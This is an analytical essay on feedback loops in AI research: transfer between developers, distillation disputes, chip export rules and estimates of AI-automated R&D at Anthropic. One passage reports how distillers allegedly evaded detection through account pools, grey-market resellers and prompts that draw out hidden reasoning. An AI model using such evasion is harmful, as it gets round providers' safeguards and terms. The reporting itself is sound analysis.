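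DeepSeek published R1's weights, a description of its training and an account of what had failed. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others improve its algorithms. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

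At least one large American company, Nvidia, trained its largest reasoning model on R1's solutions and then with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm (*Llama-Nemotron*, 2025). The finished model beat R1 on graduate-level science questions.

There is much less evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI argues that leading developers can copy trailing developers, especially those with open models, just as trailing developers copy them, but it does not measure this. The leaders no longer publish their training methods in enough detail for outsiders to check whether this happens.

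Laboratories that had already tuned PPO may have had little to gain from GRPO. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. Switching to GRPO would have saved these laboratories some computing power, but their models would probably not have reasoned much better.

The flow doesn't have to return to the leader, however. Suppose the leader's internal feedback is 0.9 and it learns from nobody. Two followers each have internal feedback of 0.7, and each passes 0.35 to the other. Together, the followers have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, which is also the whole network's number because it is larger than the leader's 0.9. The followers' gains amplify even though the leader's fade. The followers would eventually overtake the leader, though at 1.05 that could take a very long time.

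Chinese developers that release their models openly might form a loop of this kind. DeepSeek released six small versions of R1, four built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama, and its licence lets anyone train new models on R1's outputs. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to further improvement and then to more adoption. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. But a derived model strengthens research feedback only if Alibaba or another developer learns something from it, and many of these models are probably minor adaptations for a particular use.

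### What competition did to openness

The leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (January 2025) quotes Reuven Cohen, an AI consultant, calling it "by far, the most closed in every way possible". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

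After DeepSeek released R1, several other Chinese laboratories also released open-weight models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, was one of them and gave DeepSeek as a reason for the change. DeepSeek had motives besides commercial rivalry. In interviews described in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about innovating without immediate profit and proving to Chinese engineers that a domestic team could do original work.

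OpenAI has also released open models, but not its best. Its gpt-oss-120b came out in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nine points below GPT-5 and about level with a small model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. Such releases can win users from other open models without revealing much that is new.

Developers tend to close their models when they have something valuable to protect. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called open-source AI "the Path Forward" in an essay. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a much stronger model than its earlier ones, without open weights, though it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while openly releasing most of the others. If this pattern holds, open developers will stop contributing to the frontier once they catch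 up with it, and coupling will weaken just as their work could become useful to the leaders.

In Burtsev's matrix, followers learn less from leaders when leaders become more secretive, and leaders can learn more from followers when followers become more open. With two developers, the threshold depends on the product of these two flows. If one halves and the other doubles, the product is unchanged, so the pair is no closer to the threshold. Competition could therefore completely change the direction of transfer without strengthening or weakening the feedback loop.

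Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, separates how openness affects the speed of progress from how it affects the closeness of the race. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the competition around when advanced AI arrives. In a tight race, a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals more plausibly beneficial.

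Openness can narrow the gap between developers or speed up the leader, depending on who publishes. When a leader publishes something its followers lack, the gap narrows but the leader gets no faster. When followers publish something useful and the leader stays secretive, the leader speeds up and may even extend its lead. The present situation resembles the second case, with open Chinese models and closed American ones, except that some American secrets leak. The second case would be more likely than the first to bring forward the arrival of AGI.

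Bostrom also mentions absorptive capacity, an older idea from economics that companies do original research partly to stay able to understand and use other people's. DeepSeek could act on OpenAI's announcement because it already had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and staff who knew how to run the training. A developer with none of these would have gained very little from the announcement.

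This weakens Burtsev's separation of effort from coupling. If a rival's progress makes a company hire more researchers, the company may also get better at learning from that rival, which would raise its entry in the matrix along with its effort. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, and concludes that copying can't replace their own research. They may need some of that research to be able to copy.

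### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far the best open or Chinese models trail the frontier range from two to ten months. Estimates for a single model can differ by almost as much. In DeepSeek's own tests in April, its V4 model matched American models released about two months earlier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb uses a public index to estimate a gap of 2.2 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates that V4 is about eight months behind, and finds that the American lead over China has tended to be roughly that long.

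The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and distillation may inflate scores further, because a copied model can do well on familiar problems without the original's broader abilities. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for research, which consists largely of unfamiliar problems.

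The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity (October 2026), about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September), and four months for general ability (May).

Even that general figure understates the gap. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model in the data to score that high. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. OpenAI had needed more than eight months to make a similar advance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

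Although the exact number is uncertain, the lag has stayed at months rather than years. It is tempting to conclude that the followers are living off the leaders, but a steady lag can arise without any transfer. Let the leader gain 12 points a year on some index. The follower gains a certain number of points through its own work, and transfer also closes a fraction of the remaining gap each year. The gap settles where the two add up to 12. All three of these invented cases produce a gap of 4 points, or four months:

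| Explanation | Follower's own gains, points a year | Yearly rate at which transfer closes the gap | Lag now | Lag a year after transfer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel effort only | 12 | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both | 9 | 0.75 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Mostly transfer | 6 | 1.5 | 4 months | 10 months |

In the first row, the follower started late and has since advanced at the same rate as the leader. In the last row, the follower does half the work itself and learns the rest from the leader, but it never catches up because it has less to learn as it gets closer. Past scores would look the same on a chart for every row.

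Epoch AI leans towards parallel effort. It guesses that the lag has been steady because the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not changed much. But equal growth in computing power explains why the lag is steady, not why it is so short. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 points per doubling of computing power, Kimi should have been almost 16 points behind, but it was less than 2 points behind.

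Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, so general progress in algorithms explains some of the difference. Tuning to benchmarks may explain some more. The rest has to come from Moonshot's own inventions or from what it learned from others. Epoch AI thinks that distillation alone can multiply a developer's effective computing power several times.

The arrival of o1 was a partial test of whether followers learn from the leader. If they do, the gap left by a sudden jump should be temporary, whereas it should last if they depend only on parallel effort. By yaroslavvb's measure, DeepSeek's V3 trailed by almost ten months in December 2024, the widest gap on record. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap a month later, around the release of R1. Such a fast recovery, from the same base model and at so little cost, is hard to attribute to steady parallel work. It fits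 well with learning from the leader, but also with simultaneous discovery.

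## Efforts to cut rivals off from models and chips

If followers depend on what they learn from leaders, cutting them off should slow them down. American companies have tried to do this by blocking rivals from using their models, and the US government has tried by restricting first the sale and then the rental of advanced chips. Blocking access to a model reduces what rivals can learn from it, whereas withholding chips reduces how much research they can do, so the two measures should affect the feedback differently.

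### What distillation passes on

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* includes this project among several from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can train on the solution repeatedly.

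In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher's developer chose the training problems, scored the attempts or kept a large training run stable, so it has to copy again after the leader's next advance. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

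A student model that learns to write good code can still speed up research by helping its developer build the next model. Learning to answer customer complaints doesn't help with that, so the effect on the feedback depends on which skills developers copy as well as how much they copy.

### The accusations of 2026

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the models each had targeted. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the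 distillation, but did not accuse it of directing the companies.

Many of the skills on the agencies' list are useful for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Moonshot allegedly used American models to make its Kimi models better at software engineering and mathematics, and Z.ai allegedly used them to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. The list also includes customer service and legal work, which would do little for research.

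The agencies also said the companies avoided detection by spreading requests over pools of accounts and buying access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to get around the hidden chains of thought that OpenAI had introduced with o1.

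In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. It attributed more than 151 million of them, all between May and July, to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic connected the accounts because they shared a single fixed prompt for drawing out Claude's reasoning.

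Alibaba could have thrown away 99% of its exchanges and still had almost twice as many as the roughly 800,000 written examples DeepSeek used in the third stage of training R1. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the resulting models.

The advisory doesn't settle how DeepSeek made R1 either. The agencies allege that American models helped to train both R1 and its base model, V3, and that V3's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly used, including xAI's Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1. At least some of the alleged copying must therefore have been for later DeepSeek models.

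Distillation can begin very soon after a leader's release. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train on the answers it collected.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted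 to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that developers often distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems. Permission matters legally but doesn't affect the feedback, because a model learns just as much from outputs its developer used without permission.

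### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

By the autumn of 2026, American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Distillation probably matters more than Chinese developers admit, because losing copied answers would not have delayed these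 models if the answers had contributed little.

But this doesn't make copying answers the main reason for the catch-up. In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot also attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Such changes can't come from copied answers, although a model with a new architecture can still be trained on those answers.

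The test was also incomplete, because Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to get. One company's defences may therefore do little to reduce how much a follower gains from distillation as long as another company's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

Stronger defences could also block transfer that nobody objects to. The US agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers altered answers, or send them to weaker models, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know. Some of those customers will be researchers, who, like distillers, send large numbers of difficult questions.

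A better test would be to train the same base model twice at flagship scale, once on answers copied from another model and once on the developer's own data. DeepSeek's smaller comparison, with two Alibaba models, supports the view that distillation is powerful, but it doesn't show how much a developer with better data and more computing power could have achieved without distillation.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

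American developers also restrict one another. On August 1, 2025, news broke that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's access to Claude through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service in their use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. The terms forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

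OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic had cut off its access to the Claude API and called the decision disappointing. It said it had used the API for benchmarking and safety improvements, which it described as standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. Neither company has disclosed how much of OpenAI's research code Claude wrote. The cut-off is very unlikely to have affected GPT-5, which OpenAI released six days after the news.

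The case is small, but a shared coding tool transfers ability to a rival more directly than copied chatbot answers do. Before copied answers can speed up its research, the rival has to collect many of them, discard the bad ones, and use the rest to train a model good enough for its own engineers. Some of the original model's ability is lost in the process. With a shared coding tool, the rival's engineers can start writing experiments faster on the day Anthropic releases a better version.

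Alibaba may have benefited in the same way. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's answers for training and also used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture.

A developer that loses access to a tool loses only that tool's advantage over the next-best alternative. If Claude would make a rival's researchers 30% more productive and the rival's own model makes them 25% more productive, a ban on using Claude slows the rival's research by about 4%. If its own model makes them only 5% more productive, the ban slows its research by 19%. Such restrictions therefore slow weak developers much more than strong ones, and OpenAI, which had capable coding models of its own, probably lost little. However, any gains from Claude would have affected the date of AGI more at OpenAI than at a developer far behind, because OpenAI was at the frontier.

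Over time, a ban can also encourage alternatives. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's open models. Within a year, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, DeepSeek and Alibaba had open models that ranked among the world's best. The ban can't have contributed much, since Tobin attributes China's progress largely to a decade of state support.

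### The rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a data centre does not ship any goods, software or technology to a customer who only uses its chips.

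A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 reverses this. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and the bureau decides on each application individually. Data centres that already had such customers can keep serving them only if they obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also covers computing power that someone else uses to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant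 Computing Power* (2026).

The licence requirement begins at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one data centre or a linked group. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips. A company could therefore still train a late-2024 model like V3 without a licence, but not a much larger one in any reasonable time.

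Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses overseas access entirely. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. With a 12-month gap, K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

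Moonshot may keep some of that access, because some data centres could obtain licences. The company has also stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe, although the rule applies there too, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The same person said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag behind the frontier would therefore grow by three months, assuming each new model still got as close to the frontier as the last one did. If each model instead brings only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former pace and fall further behind every year.

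The feedback delay might also lengthen if Moonshot's researchers have to wait longer for a better model to help them. A longer delay would matter most once research is fast.

Chip controls and blocked distillation also affect different stages of a model's development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, and so slow intermediate releases in the near term. Limits on rented computing power affect pretraining, the large run that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. The safeguards against distillation contributed to GLM-5.5 missing its November release date, and the chip rule could push the release from the end of the year into 2027.

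Other companies will soon use the chips that Chinese companies give up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare computing capacity. If American developers rent that capacity, total research effort will hardly fall, and the companies most likely to reach AGI first will do more of it. A policy meant to hold China back could then bring AGI closer, though probably only slightly, given how much these companies already spend.

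### Why chips and copied answers affect the feedback differently

The earlier example of a leader and a follower can show the difference. Their internal feedback is 0.9 and 0.7, and the follower learns from the leader at a strength of 0.5 and passes back 0.1. One measure below halves the follower's effort, and the other halves what it learns from the leader. The calculation leaves out delays:

| Measure | Network reproduction number | What happens to a head start |
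|---|---|---|
| None | 1.045 | Grows |
| Follower has half the effort | 1.045 | Grows about a fifth more slowly |
| Follower learns half as much | 0.987 | Fades |

The follower's effort cancels out of the network reproduction number, just as effort does for a single developer. Blocking distillation weakens the feedback, but research still gets harder as it did before.

A severe chip shortage could also lower the reproduction number, because developers need chips to test their models' ideas. If the shortage reduced the follower's internal feedback from 0.7 to 0.5, the pair would be exactly at the threshold.

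If the leader learned nothing from the follower, the network reproduction number would be 0.9 with or without the block on distillation. But with the block, one unit of gain at the leader would eventually produce about 18 units across both developers instead of almost 27, and the whole difference would come from smaller gains at the follower.

The two measures also reinforce each other. Distillation saves computing power, so a developer that loses access to American models needs more chips to achieve the same result. Reuters notes that widespread distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers draw on abilities that American companies paid to create.

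### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Critics of the chip controls argue that scarcity encourages developers to find methods that need fewer chips. If they publish those methods, everyone's research speeds up, including the leader's. Soon after R1's release, Swanson and Tobin wrote in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that the restrictions appeared to have accelerated Chinese efforts to do more with fewer resources. They also expected companies around the world to copy DeepSeek's low-cost approach, because DeepSeek had openly shared the details.

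A shortage of chips may also encourage developers to release their models openly. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can release its model's weights and let companies elsewhere run it. Chip controls could therefore make it easier for leading developers to learn from followers, even while reducing the followers' effort.

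DeepSeek is a weaker example than it first appears, because it wasn't very short of chips. By 2021, before the controls began, it had acquired at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the US government's 2022 limits. The government took about a year to ban those chips. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told Swanson and Tobin that DeepSeek would have found it harder to produce its model if officials had acted faster.

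Developers with plenty of chips also have good reason to save computing power. Google owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet it used AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training. Finding an efficient method usually takes many experiments, which need chips, so a developer with few chips may want efficient methods more but take longer to find them.

Chip scarcity has had clearer effects on users. Within days of releasing Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot had to acknowledge that the model was extremely slow to use. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems. Moonshot expects the interval between its releases to double, which suggests it does not expect clever methods to make up for lost chips.

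A follower that lost many of its chips would need a large efficiency gain to make up for them. If doubling research effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, halving it slows progress by 29%. To return to its old pace, the follower would have to become 41% more productive, on top of any improvements it would have made anyway. GLM-5.4's design might be an advance of that size if Z.ai's comparison is accurate, but Z.ai might have developed it even with unlimited chips, since smaller models are cheaper for everyone to run.

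A published method may help the leader more than the developer that found it. Suppose a follower with 50,000 chips finds a way to do the same work with 10% less computing power. The saving is worth about 5,600 extra chips to the follower and about 56,000 to a leader with 500,000 chips.

This return flow could also undo the effect of blocking distillation. In the example, if the follower learns half as much from the leader, the pair crosses the threshold only when the leader learns from the follower at a strength above 0.12, rather than 0.06. If scarcity doubled the useful work that followers published, the pair would be as close to amplification as before. American leaders don't disclose which Chinese methods they have adopted, so outsiders can't tell how strong the return flow is.

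Scarcity also pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If so, the controls would be less able to slow China as AI neared the level where a delay might matter most.

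## Automated research inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders can see that Chinese developers copy American models, but to learn how much AI contributes to research inside an American company, they depend on what the company measures and chooses to publish. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that each leading developer reports different statistics, which may not be the ones that matter most.

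Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much a Claude model contributed.

In a July post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. The figure measures how much OpenAI uses its models, not how much they help.

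Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

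Both statements could be true. Research gets harder as it advances, so AI could contribute a lot and still only keep progress at its old rate. It's also possible that the company started to benefit more from AI between October and late November, or that Kavukcuoglu was more optimistic than the company's measurements justified.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data, including unreleased models' scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were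 closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

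METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Such factors can accelerate progress. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

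Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

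Code output is a firmer measure, but it also needs interpreting. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) argued that this means each researcher's output has at least doubled, provided the code is as good as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard economic formula gives an increase in output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

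Even that doesn't make the company 2.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. Experiments also need chips, so someone who writes them 12 times as fast may spend most of the day waiting for results.

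### What a doubled pace implies

Anthropic's pace can double even if each round of gains is smaller than the last. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would keep progress at one unit a year, and each unit of progress helps research enough to produce another s units. If s is below 1, total progress builds up to 1 + s + s² + …, or 1/(1 − s), units a year, the same sum as in the opening example. A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the pace, although it is far below the threshold of 1, above which gains would grow from cycle to cycle.

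The same formula gives the strength that would explain each of METR's figures if AI caused the whole acceleration:

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Loop strength that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would be working at 1.18 times its old pace without AI, and the strength of the feedback would be about 0.4 instead of 0.47.

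These figures assume that the effects have finished building up. A loop above 1 could also have doubled the pace by October if it had only recently become that strong. It would then keep raising the pace, whereas with a loop of 0.5 the pace should level off at about double unless AI becomes more useful for research. METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen further. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

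### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from its separate parts. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself is

return to research × ε × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. The gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is ε. The 6.5 converts algorithmic efficiency back into index points, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.

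The condition therefore requires ε to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, one extra point makes research 15% more productive, the research makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, and the better algorithms add one more point. A point is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

The estimate of ε uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of its coding tool in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop's strength is roughly 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6.

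The survey is weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and framing, among other things. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

It also measures the productivity of staff, who account for only part of the cost of research. According to one cited estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight in research, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, and the strength of the loop falls to about 0.2.

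But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think ε is probably increasing. Suppose staff productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times that starting level over the last six. The average would be the same, but the loop's strength would have risen from about 0.3 to just over 1. In the recent polls, staff reported being 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, those answers, taken at face value, would also put the loop above the threshold.

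The return to research is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely, and the choice among them can decide the result:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the frontier | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.6 |
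| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The last row uses the same 9% gain per point and still crosses the threshold. This result deserves weight because the row includes the later stages of training, which the other rows leave out and which have produced much of the progress since o1.

Tadepalli reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI progress feeds back in two ways. AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the return on each to exceed 1. If AI can do more tasks but the number of chips and the work per chip stay the same, the company spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks. If each chip does more work but many tasks still need people, those tasks limit the pace of research.

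His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for the work done per chip. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

### One developer or the whole field

The inputs to the calibration differ in scope. The estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from models by many developers, and the estimate of growth in chips covers the whole world. The conversion of 6.5 comes from comparing models from different companies. The headcount figures cover a few leading laboratories, and the productivity survey and the 16 points come only from Anthropic.

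Each developer makes some of the field's algorithmic improvements itself and learns the rest from others, so 0.6 is not an estimate of Anthropic's internal feedback alone. If a quarter of Anthropic's improvement came from outside, its internal feedback would be about 0.45, and transfer from other developers would supply the other 0.15.

The result is closer to a reproduction number for the whole network of developers. If all developers were alike, their internal feedback and the transfer between them would add up to 0.6. But Anthropic probably gets more from AI than most of its rivals do, so the real figure for the network is likely to be lower than one calculated from Anthropic's staff.

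METR's figures also don't separate internal acceleration from catching up with rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic may also have been catching up with rivals, partly by learning from them, which would look like internal acceleration in its own scores.

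A developer could separate internal feedback from transfer by recording where each improvement in its next model came from. Anthropic may already have some of this data. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had access to records that attribute progress to specific members of staff.

### The time around the loop

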